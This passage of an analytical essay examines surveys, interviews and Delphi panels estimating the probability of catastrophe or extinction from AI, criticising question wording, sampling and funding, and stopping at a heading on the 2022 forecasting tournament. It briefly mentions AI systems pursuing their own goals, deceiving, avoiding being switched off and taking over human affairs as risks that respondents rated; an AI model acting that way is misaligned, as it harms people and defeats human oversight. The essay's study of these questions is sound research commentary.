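Respondents answer in percentages, and people who rarely deal with very small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something like "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". Ezra Karger and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2023 experiment that accompanied their forecasting tournament. The participants were members of the public with college degrees, not AI researchers. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of an AI catastrophe in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers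 given without this help. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which change made the difference. The examples may also have lowered people's estimates too much. Someone who has just read about lightning may feel that an unfamiliar disaster must be even rarer, although the lightning figure is not evidence about AI risk.

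Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that AI researchers make the same mistake. A respondent who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents give much higher figures, and it would be strange if they also meant a tiny probability by 10% or 50%. She knows of only one case where the effect has appeared, and it isn't clear that the lower answers are better. Finally, people who have thought more about the subject, and have presumably come across other improbable events in doing so, give somewhat higher probabilities.

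The argument about whole numbers works only for people who already have a tiny probability in mind and round it. Many respondents may have no number in mind until they see the question, and someone who wants to say "small" on a scale from 0 to 100 could well choose 5. The last argument is weak too, because worry may lead people to think about the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about a similar comparison. Grace's point about the higher answers is much stronger, because a researcher who writes 25% or 50% is not trying to express a chance of one in a million.

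The format therefore casts more doubt on the 5% median than on the finding that many researchers are seriously worried. Many researchers also work with probabilities every day, and some had views on the question before the survey, so the format may affect their answers less. AI Impacts could test how much it affects them by giving the "1 in X" format to a random group in its next survey, as it already does with other wordings.

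### How "disempowerment" disappears

Journalists and others who summarize the survey often mention extinction and leave out "severe disempowerment". Grace and colleagues do the same in their heading for the results, "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

It is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues note that answers to the extinction questions were close to those for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI, and suggest that respondents were mostly thinking of extinction or severe disempowerment in both cases. This leaves open how much of the probability was for extinction alone. Grace says in the FAQ that literal extinction may account for only a small part of it, because some respondents wrote comments about other disasters and because AI researchers, in her experience, often worry more about those.

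Logically, the published figure is an upper limit on the probability of extinction alone. A respondent who answers 5% could consistently put extinction alone at 4% or 0.01%, but not above 5%. The answers give no lower limit, so "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is a stronger claim than the data support.

Even the upper limit holds only if respondents answer consistently, and the higher median for loss of control alone shows that as a group they do not always do so. Answers about extinction alone might be inconsistent in the same way, but only a survey that asked about it could show this.

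### Two dates for almost the same event

The survey's forecasts of human-level machines are the clearest evidence that wording can change the answers. In 2023, the forecast date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, although the two events should nearly coincide.

Respondents also answered in different forms, half giving probabilities and half giving numbers of years. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, lists the median answers before any curve-fitting or averaging.

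| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Even when the event is the same, forecasts depend on whether respondents answer in years or in probabilities. The group that answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, but the group that answered in probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years. When both the event and the form of the answer differ, the results are very hard to reconcile. The median respondent in one group expected a 90% chance that machines could do every task within 50 years, while the median in another group was a 10% chance that they could do every occupation in that time.

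AI Impacts formed these groups at random, so their members should hold similar views on average. If researchers had settled beliefs about when machines will match people, the groups' answers would imply roughly the same date. The large gap suggests that many respondents work out an answer only when they see the question, and that its details affect that answer. Adamczewski notes that some people would call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", because there may be no single belief for the survey to measure.

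Other explanations are possible. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also suggest that people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to. Before the question on full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made full automation seem further away.

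The assumption about science cannot explain much of the gap. Someone who held the median views in the table would give HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years if science continues undisturbed, and full automation a 2% chance over the same period without that condition. To reconcile the two, they would have to believe that science has at most about a one-in-fifteen chance of avoiding major disruption (2 ÷ 30). Few researchers can be that pessimistic. The other explanations are more plausible, but in most of them people's answers depend on what the question brings to mind.

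Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to both questions, with equal weight, because readers will remember only one date whatever the researchers publish. His method gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six reported only the earlier forecast, for tasks, one reported both, and the rest reported neither. A combined figure would prevent articles from choosing one forecast over the other, but it would also hide the inconsistency between them, which is one of the survey's most important findings about these forecasts.

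The gap between the two forecasts has been more than 50 years in every wave, so it isn't an accident of one sample. AI Impacts keeps its wording nearly constant, so a change in the answers to one question can still show a change in researchers' outlook. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is some evidence of such a change even if neither date is very reliable.

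Grace replies that the four questions about extinction, including the one on "extremely bad" outcomes, all had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. That is close agreement compared with the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. But the four questions are also much more alike than the two forecasts, since all of them mention human extinction and ask for a percentage. Their similar medians show that the answers withstand small changes in wording, but the change in the lightning experiment was large.

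### The choice of questions, venues and funders

Dietterich's more basic complaint was that the survey looks at AI from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He told Scientific American that he liked some of the questions, but that the survey focused on how much people should worry instead of on careful analysis of the risks. He also thought almost any answer to a question that takes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for granted could support an alarming conclusion.

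Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to include the topic. The published results give little sign that assuming HLMI inflates the figures, since the mean probability of disaster in 2023 was lower on the question that assumed it than on those that did not. Dietterich's broader worry is harder to answer. A questionnaire that keeps returning to a danger may make it seem more credible, and AI Impacts has not compared its results with those of a questionnaire that raises the subject only at the end.

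Mitchell objected that even the expanded list of venues left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held views similar to those of authors from the original two, with HLMI forecasts that differed by about three months. The larger list therefore did not distort the comparison with earlier years, but all six venues publish mainly technical work, so the finding does not show what ethics researchers would say. The results describe people who publish in those six venues, and calling them the views of "AI experts" implies that people who study the technology's effects on society are not experts on its risks.

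The article's sharpest criticism is about funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI one of its main concerns. The journal paper lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the survey's funders. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, said some people in the field resent the movement's influence and think the focus on existential risk takes attention away from other issues.

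Grace told Scientific American that criticism of AI Impacts simply for belonging to this movement is "probably hard to head off". She said that she had written an article setting out the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the FAQ she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to flatter its funders. She also says that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

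Paying respondents would indeed be a strange expense for anyone trying to rig a survey. Grace and colleagues also registered their plan for the 2023 analysis in advance and put the questions and anonymised data online, where critics can check the calculations. But the ease of finding money is less reassuring than Grace suggests. Funders may give readily because they already consider the subject important, in which case nobody needs to bend the results to please them. They would instead influence which surveys exist and what they ask. Tim van Erven, the Amsterdam researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. With other priorities, AI Impacts might have asked respondents to describe the mechanism before giving a number.

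## How the answer changes with who is asked and what is asked

AI Impacts asks the same kind of people nearly the same questions in each survey. Other researchers have surveyed philosophers, AI models, staff at AI companies and people who work on preventing disasters, and few reused the AI Impacts wording. Their headline figures range from 3% to 77%. Part of this spread comes from real differences of opinion between groups, but much of it comes from questions that measure different things.

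### Four groups with one questionnaire

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey shows how much the choice of group matters, because all the respondents answered the same questions. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later set. Their risk question took the same form as AI Impacts' later question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and both assumed that HLMI will exist. Müller and Bostrom described the worst outcome as "existential catastrophe", while AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports the survey's results for each group.

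| Group | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

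The two conference groups gave a probability roughly three times as high as the other two groups did. Their members had attended events that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise or host, so they knew who was asking. The people at the 2012 conferences wanted AI research to return to its original goal of general intelligence, while many at the philosophy conference distrusted grand claims about progress. The philosophy group's high figure is consistent with that distrust, because people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can still think it would be dangerous.

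Across all 170 answers, the mean was 18%. The 2012 conferences supplied 72 of the answers, because 65% of their participants replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. If everyone invited had answered like the respondents from their own group, the mean would have been about 12%. The paper's summary gives the experts' estimate of the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as about one in three. That figure matches the answers from the two conference groups, but the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors put the chance at about one in five.

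The 6% and 8% from the two technical groups are close to the mean of 9% that Grace and colleagues found for a similar question in 2023. The groups had only 26 and 29 people, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that technical researchers gave much the same answer a decade apart.

The disagreement is much older than these surveys. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

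### One worry per person

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. The team believes its survey, which received 4,260 responses, is the largest of AI researchers so far. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) is the team's first report on the survey, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers to this open question in detail. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, or about 126 of 3,718.

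The team invited nearly 100,000 researchers and included 4,260 of them, about 4%, in the analysis. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Roughly four in ten of those people are missing from the analysis, and another 542 are missing from the results for the question about worries. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities. Nonresponse is at least as much of a concern here as it was for AI Impacts, though it is hard to guess how the missing answers would have changed the result. A survey about values and the public's role in AI may appeal most to researchers who already care about its everyday social effects.

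The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into topics, points out that existential risk was not among the ten most frequent. She follows the question in her article's title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not".

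Small differences in the number of mentions can move a topic several places in the ranking, because the answers are spread over more than 40 topics. Existential risk came sixteenth, but about 22 more mentions would have tied it with the topic in tenth place. The team also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One respondent whose answer was counted under "disempowerment" predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asks about. Existential risk and these four topics together account for at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count towards several topics. A share of 12% would be larger than that of any single topic on the list, although many of these answers have nothing to do with extinction. It would be equally reasonable to merge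 the topics about how people use AI, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of those. Existential risk is the main worry of a small minority under any reasonable grouping.

All of this is consistent with the median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. When each person can name only one worry, a danger that every respondent ranked second would get no mentions. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and also feel sure that AI will fill the next election campaign with fake videos. She may name whatever is most likely, closest in time, or nearest to her own work when asked what worries her most. She may also find it hard to feel anxious about a 5% chance with no date.

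The two results are still hard to reconcile. A researcher who multiplied probability by harm would calculate that a 5% chance of eight billion deaths means 400 million expected deaths, far more than she could plausibly expect from fake videos. So either researchers do not choose their main worry this way, or many of them do not mean "5%" as literally as the multiplication requires. Neither survey shows which explanation is right.

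Karanam's "suggests not" therefore goes further than the question allows. O'Donovan and colleagues are more careful, writing that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. But they also conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already cause clear concern instead of speculating about future ones. A count of first choices can't support that conclusion, because people can want action on a risk without ranking it first. Few residents of a city near a fault line would name earthquakes as their main worry, but most would still want strict building rules.

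Answers also differed by whether respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. About half agreed that it is. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

### People who work on existential risk

Some of the highest figures come from people who work on existential risk professionally. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest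 answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

The questions differ in ways that partly offset each other. The Summit question sets a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it doesn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. Some did not count a future in which AI systems run the world but carry on human values. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

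Selection probably matters more than any of this. People seldom devote a career to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, and those who come to consider it unlikely tend to leave for other work. The organisers then chose whom to invite, and at least one critic complained that they favoured a particular school of thought within the field. Such a group was already worried about the risk before anyone asked, though its members may well be right and have probably studied the risk more closely than people outside the field.

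### Whether knowing the arguments raises concern

If people who have studied the risk are more worried, others might also worry more once they knew the arguments. Severin Field examined this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and about 16% worked in industry. About 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he found through a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety that also funded the study.

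Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Another was "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

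Respondents also rated general statements about risk, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is far above UCL's 3%, but it is much easier to agree that a danger deserves concern than to name it as one's greatest worry. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but a journalist could use them to write opposite headlines about the same group of people.

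Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the risk and its economic effects, puts this more firmly, citing him as having shown that experts disagree partly because they differ in their exposure to the main safety considerations. His survey does not establish this, since concern may instead lead people to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. In that case, teaching sceptics the terms would do little to change their views.

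Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, explaining about 5% of the variation in it. The ten or so safety researchers may account for much of that correlation. They know the terms because of their work, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics. Many of them presumably applied for a fellowship in AI safety because they were already worried.

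Field's survey also included an experiment that tested more directly whether ignorance of the arguments keeps concern low. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and measured their views before and after they read it. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI systems whose goals do not match human values. The fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. If ignorance were keeping concern low, the warnings should have raised it more than the news article did. Views barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts.

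That result slightly favours the second reading. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A semester's course might change researchers' views even if a short extract doesn't. The best test would be to offer such a course to a random half of a group of researchers and compare the two halves' views a year later.

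The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning. A sceptic could use this to argue that people fear AI because they do not understand how it works. Anyone who rejects that inference should be just as careful about claiming that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't read enough.

### Inside and outside the leading companies

Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and nine were academics. The interviewees discussed whether AI systems will take over AI research and then improve themselves faster and faster (an "intelligence explosion"),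 and were not required to give a probability of extinction.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the others. This proportion is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and asked early participants to recommend others who "might have thought deeply about this". People who consider the idea silly had little reason to accept the invitation.

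In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. Company researchers said their leaders encourage discussion of these scenarios, but one participant said that anyone who raises them in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

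Participants explained the difference in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched systems improve quickly and seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so the difference may exist before anyone sees an unreleased model. More sceptical participants noted that companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will do. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. These explanations could all be true, but only the first is a reason to trust company researchers more.

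The larger surveys do not show the same contrast between industry and universities. Karanam reports that about equally small shares of respondents in both groups considered existential risk a main worry, and AI Impacts found the same median risk estimate for both in 2023. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. But "industry" in these surveys covers any firm that employs AI researchers, and only a few firms build the most advanced systems. The interviews may reflect a divide between those few firms and everyone else, but 25 interviewees are too few to confirm this.

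### The same question put to language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked 241 large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) the general version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

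The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately, because the models are not independent. They come from 33 developers, so many are closely related, and they are trained on overlapping collections of text that probably include the AI Impacts results and articles about them. In 18% of cases, the explanation given with the figure referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Counting the models as extra experts would therefore count the published human estimates twice. Developers also train their models to respond in particular ways, which may narrow the range of answers further.

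Kauk makes the same point, and warns that the models' answers may give the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people. He also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may reflect better knowledge of what AI can do, or closer familiarity with what people have written about it. Newer models did not give higher figures.

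### Who counts as an expert

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 participants in conferences on general AI, 2012 | Probability of existential catastrophe in the long run, assuming HLMI | Mean 24% |
| 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 2013 | The same | Mean 8% |
| 1,321 authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Probability that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
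| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| 111 AI experts, published 2025 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| 25 researchers in interviews, 2025 | Risks from the automation of AI research | 20 put it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| 59 Summit attendees, 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
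| 241 language models, 2026 | Same question as the 1,321 authors | Median 10%, mean 10.2% |

The right-hand column mixes probabilities with shares of respondents, so readers can't use it to rank the groups by how worried they are. But where the questions are similar, people who chose to work on general AI or its dangers give markedly higher figures than technical researchers do, so the answer depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

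The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, argues that most AI researchers are not experts on this question. He says they specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, which no more qualifies them in AI safety than writing software qualifies someone in cybersecurity. He has a point, since many of Field's respondents did not know basic terms in the safety literature. But nobody can demonstrate skill at predicting extinction the way a security specialist can by breaking into a system. Yampolskiy's own estimate is 99%, and his definition of an expert would give more weight to people who share his concern.

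O'Donovan and colleagues lean the other way. They think that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats, while the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. They say surveys that ask for probabilities "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. This is a fair criticism of a headline that gives only a median, but AI Impacts publishes the whole range of answers, and a question that allows only one worry also leaves out a good deal. In the interviews, the researchers with access to the newest systems took an intelligence explosion most seriously, which complicates the idea that closeness to the technology makes people less dramatic.

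The most eminent scientists also disagree about the size of the risk. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, LeCun puts the risk at 0% and Hinton at about 50%.

The question is hard partly because it calls for several kinds of knowledge. AI researchers may know best how quickly the technology is improving, and safety researchers how well the methods of controlling it work. Whether governments would react in time is a question for people who study politics, and judging whether a disaster could kill everyone takes some knowledge of biology and past catastrophes. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to rate their own expertise on the survey's questions from 0 to 9, and the average was 5.85. A survey could ask each kind of specialist only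 about the part they know and then combine the answers, but none of the surveys in the table did so.

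## Delphi panels and forecasting tournaments

Participants in Delphi panels and forecasting tournaments see what others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers, whereas a survey records opinions before any such exchange. Researchers have used both panels and tournaments to study risks from AI, most recently in the MIT FutureTech study of June 2026, and both have produced widely quoted percentages.

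### What discussion adds and what it can damage

In a Delphi study, participants first answer alone. Before each new round, they see the spread of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the MIT study, gives two main reasons for using this method: experts can learn from each other's arguments without deferring to the most senior person in the room, and they can resolve disagreements that arise only because someone misread a definition.

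For example, one of their panellists objected that others were overlooking that most toxic content comes from users who prod the system for it. Another, after reading the comments on AI that performs worse for some groups than for others, found it unclear whether to count all the harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI. An ordinary survey would have averaged answers based on both readings without anyone noticing.

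Sharing answers makes the panellists' estimates less independent. When many people estimate something separately, some of their errors cancel out in the average. Once they have seen the group's answers, they may move towards them simply because other people gave them. Suppose five panellists put a risk at 2, 4, 10, 20 and 44%, and each then moves halfway towards the median of 10%. The new answers are 6, 7, 10, 15 and 27%. The range has halved and the panel looks much more united, although its members have learned nothing about the risk except what the others thought.

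Panelists also drop out between rounds. Those who find that most of the group disagrees with them may decide that another hour of questions isn't worth their time, and the remaining answers will then show more agreement than the full panel had. If the two least worried people in the example left after the first round, the mean of the remaining original answers would rise from 16% to almost 25% without anyone changing their mind.

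### How the MIT panel worked

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a think tank, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, and 84% met both conditions. AI Impacts, by contrast, invites anyone who has published at a leading AI venue, whether or not they have worked on risk. Of the panellists who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people worked at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America.

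The team found panellists in four ways. It wrote to people in its database of authors and conference participants, and asked those who took part to suggest colleagues. It invited 826 people through these two routes, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. It also approached people through professional networks and published a form that anyone could use to volunteer. A response rate can't be calculated for the last two routes, which may have supplied as many as 109 of the 272 panellists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

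The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Panellists saw charts of the group's earlier answers and read each other's comments, with an AI-generated summary at the top. The form was prefilled with their own earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. All three rounds were completed by 214 people (79%). Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, but they don't report whether the other 58 held different views or how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from the paper how much the discussion changed people's answers.

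Many panellists are also authors of the paper. It lists 188 authors, and Burnham's article for MIT's business school, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, identifies a core team of five, so up to 183 authors may have sat on the panel. One panellist, Mark Esposito, calls himself "one of 272 co-authors" in Berkman Klein's *Priority AI risks* (2026), although 272 is the number of panellists. Saeri and colleagues don't say whether panellists knew before they answered that they could become authors. If they did, the offer may have attracted people who wanted a publication and encouraged them to stay to the end, but it gave them no obvious reason to rate the risks higher or lower. A panellist who praises the study in public may also be one of its authors, so the praise can't be assumed to be independent.

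The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which employs two of the listed authors, funded the study. The bank reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

The panel rated 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. For each risk, each panellist divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

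Each panellist did this twice, once for "business as usual" and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because it feared that details such as a spending target would steer the answers. As a result, one panellist may have imagined strict new laws and another a few voluntary audits.

Under business as usual, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. A dash in the table marks a figure that appears only in the study's charts.

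| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | – |
| Environmental harm | 34 | – | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | – | 11% |

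"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

All these percentages are means, and the charts on the study's website, MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, label them that way. The panellists disagreed most about the catastrophic level, and a few very high answers may have pulled the means up. "Experts see a 10% chance" may therefore not describe a typical panellist's view.

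The number 18 is also less certain than it appears. The mean for false information was 12.8%, but a different sample of similar experts could plausibly have produced a mean anywhere from 8.9% to 18.1%. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient level for comparing the risks, and note that small changes to the definitions of harm could have moved some risks across it.

The panel did not estimate an overall chance of catastrophe, and in the study's press release the researchers warn against combining the 18 probabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were all independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same disaster. The real categories lie between these extremes because some of them overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

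The overlap also affects the count. A researcher who split weapons and cyberattacks into two categories, or merged the three about false or manipulative information, could get a number other than 18 from a panel with the same beliefs.

The panel expected ordinary precautions to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from weapons, dangerous capabilities and AI with its own goals, and to cut it by more than half for competitive dynamics, but this finding has received less attention. Panellists may have thought these risks were especially easy to reduce, but high estimates also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues can't distinguish between the two explanations.

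The panel was divided over which risks to worry about most. All 272 members could choose three risks as their main concerns, including risks outside their own expertise. Only 26.8% chose the top-ranked risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although the specialists who rated its severity placed it twentieth.

### Why these figures are not estimates of existential risk

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved "more than 1 million human deaths", a financial loss of over $100 billion, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

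The $100 billion financial condition is by far the easiest to meet. That sum is less than a thousandth of what the world economy now produces in a year, and Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people, caused about $125 billion of damage. The condition on deaths is much harder to meet, but the COVID-19 pandemic, with more than seven million reported deaths, exceeded it several times over without coming close to ending humanity.

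The losses also don't have to come from a single disaster. A panellist could reach $100 billion by adding up five years of AI-assisted fraud at $20 billion a year. At least one panellist reasoned this way about a different risk, adding up the cost of poor AI decisions across the world economy. The team originally set the bar at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, partly because some kinds of damage already exceed $10 billion a year. The next level down still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

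The catastrophic level on the panellists' scale has no upper limit and includes an "existential threat to humanity". Someone who fears extinction and someone who expects a very expensive wave of cybercrime could therefore give the same answer, and the published percentages do not distinguish them. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the conditions are not equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

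The figures are easy to confuse with those from AI Impacts because some are almost the same size. The MIT panel gave about a 17% chance that AI pursuing its own goals would cause at least a Katrina-sized loss within five years. The researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a mean probability of 18.3% for human extinction or severe disempowerment, with no time limit.

It is also unclear how much of the harm panellists attributed to AI. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a forum post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes and not just AI. If not, he suggested, the panel may have associated AI with dangers that exist anyway, because AI is becoming part of almost everything. This is a serious objection for risks such as cyberattacks and inequality, which were large before modern AI. The study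 could have tested it by asking some panellists how likely the same losses would be if AI stopped improving.

Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and they cite two, both guidelines from US agencies that manage dams. A dam regulator would act on a 10% chance of a million deaths, but would also want to know whether the figure referred to deaths or to money. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is still worth a good deal of effort to prevent, and Saeri and colleagues make a reasonable case for that effort without referring to extinction.

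### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

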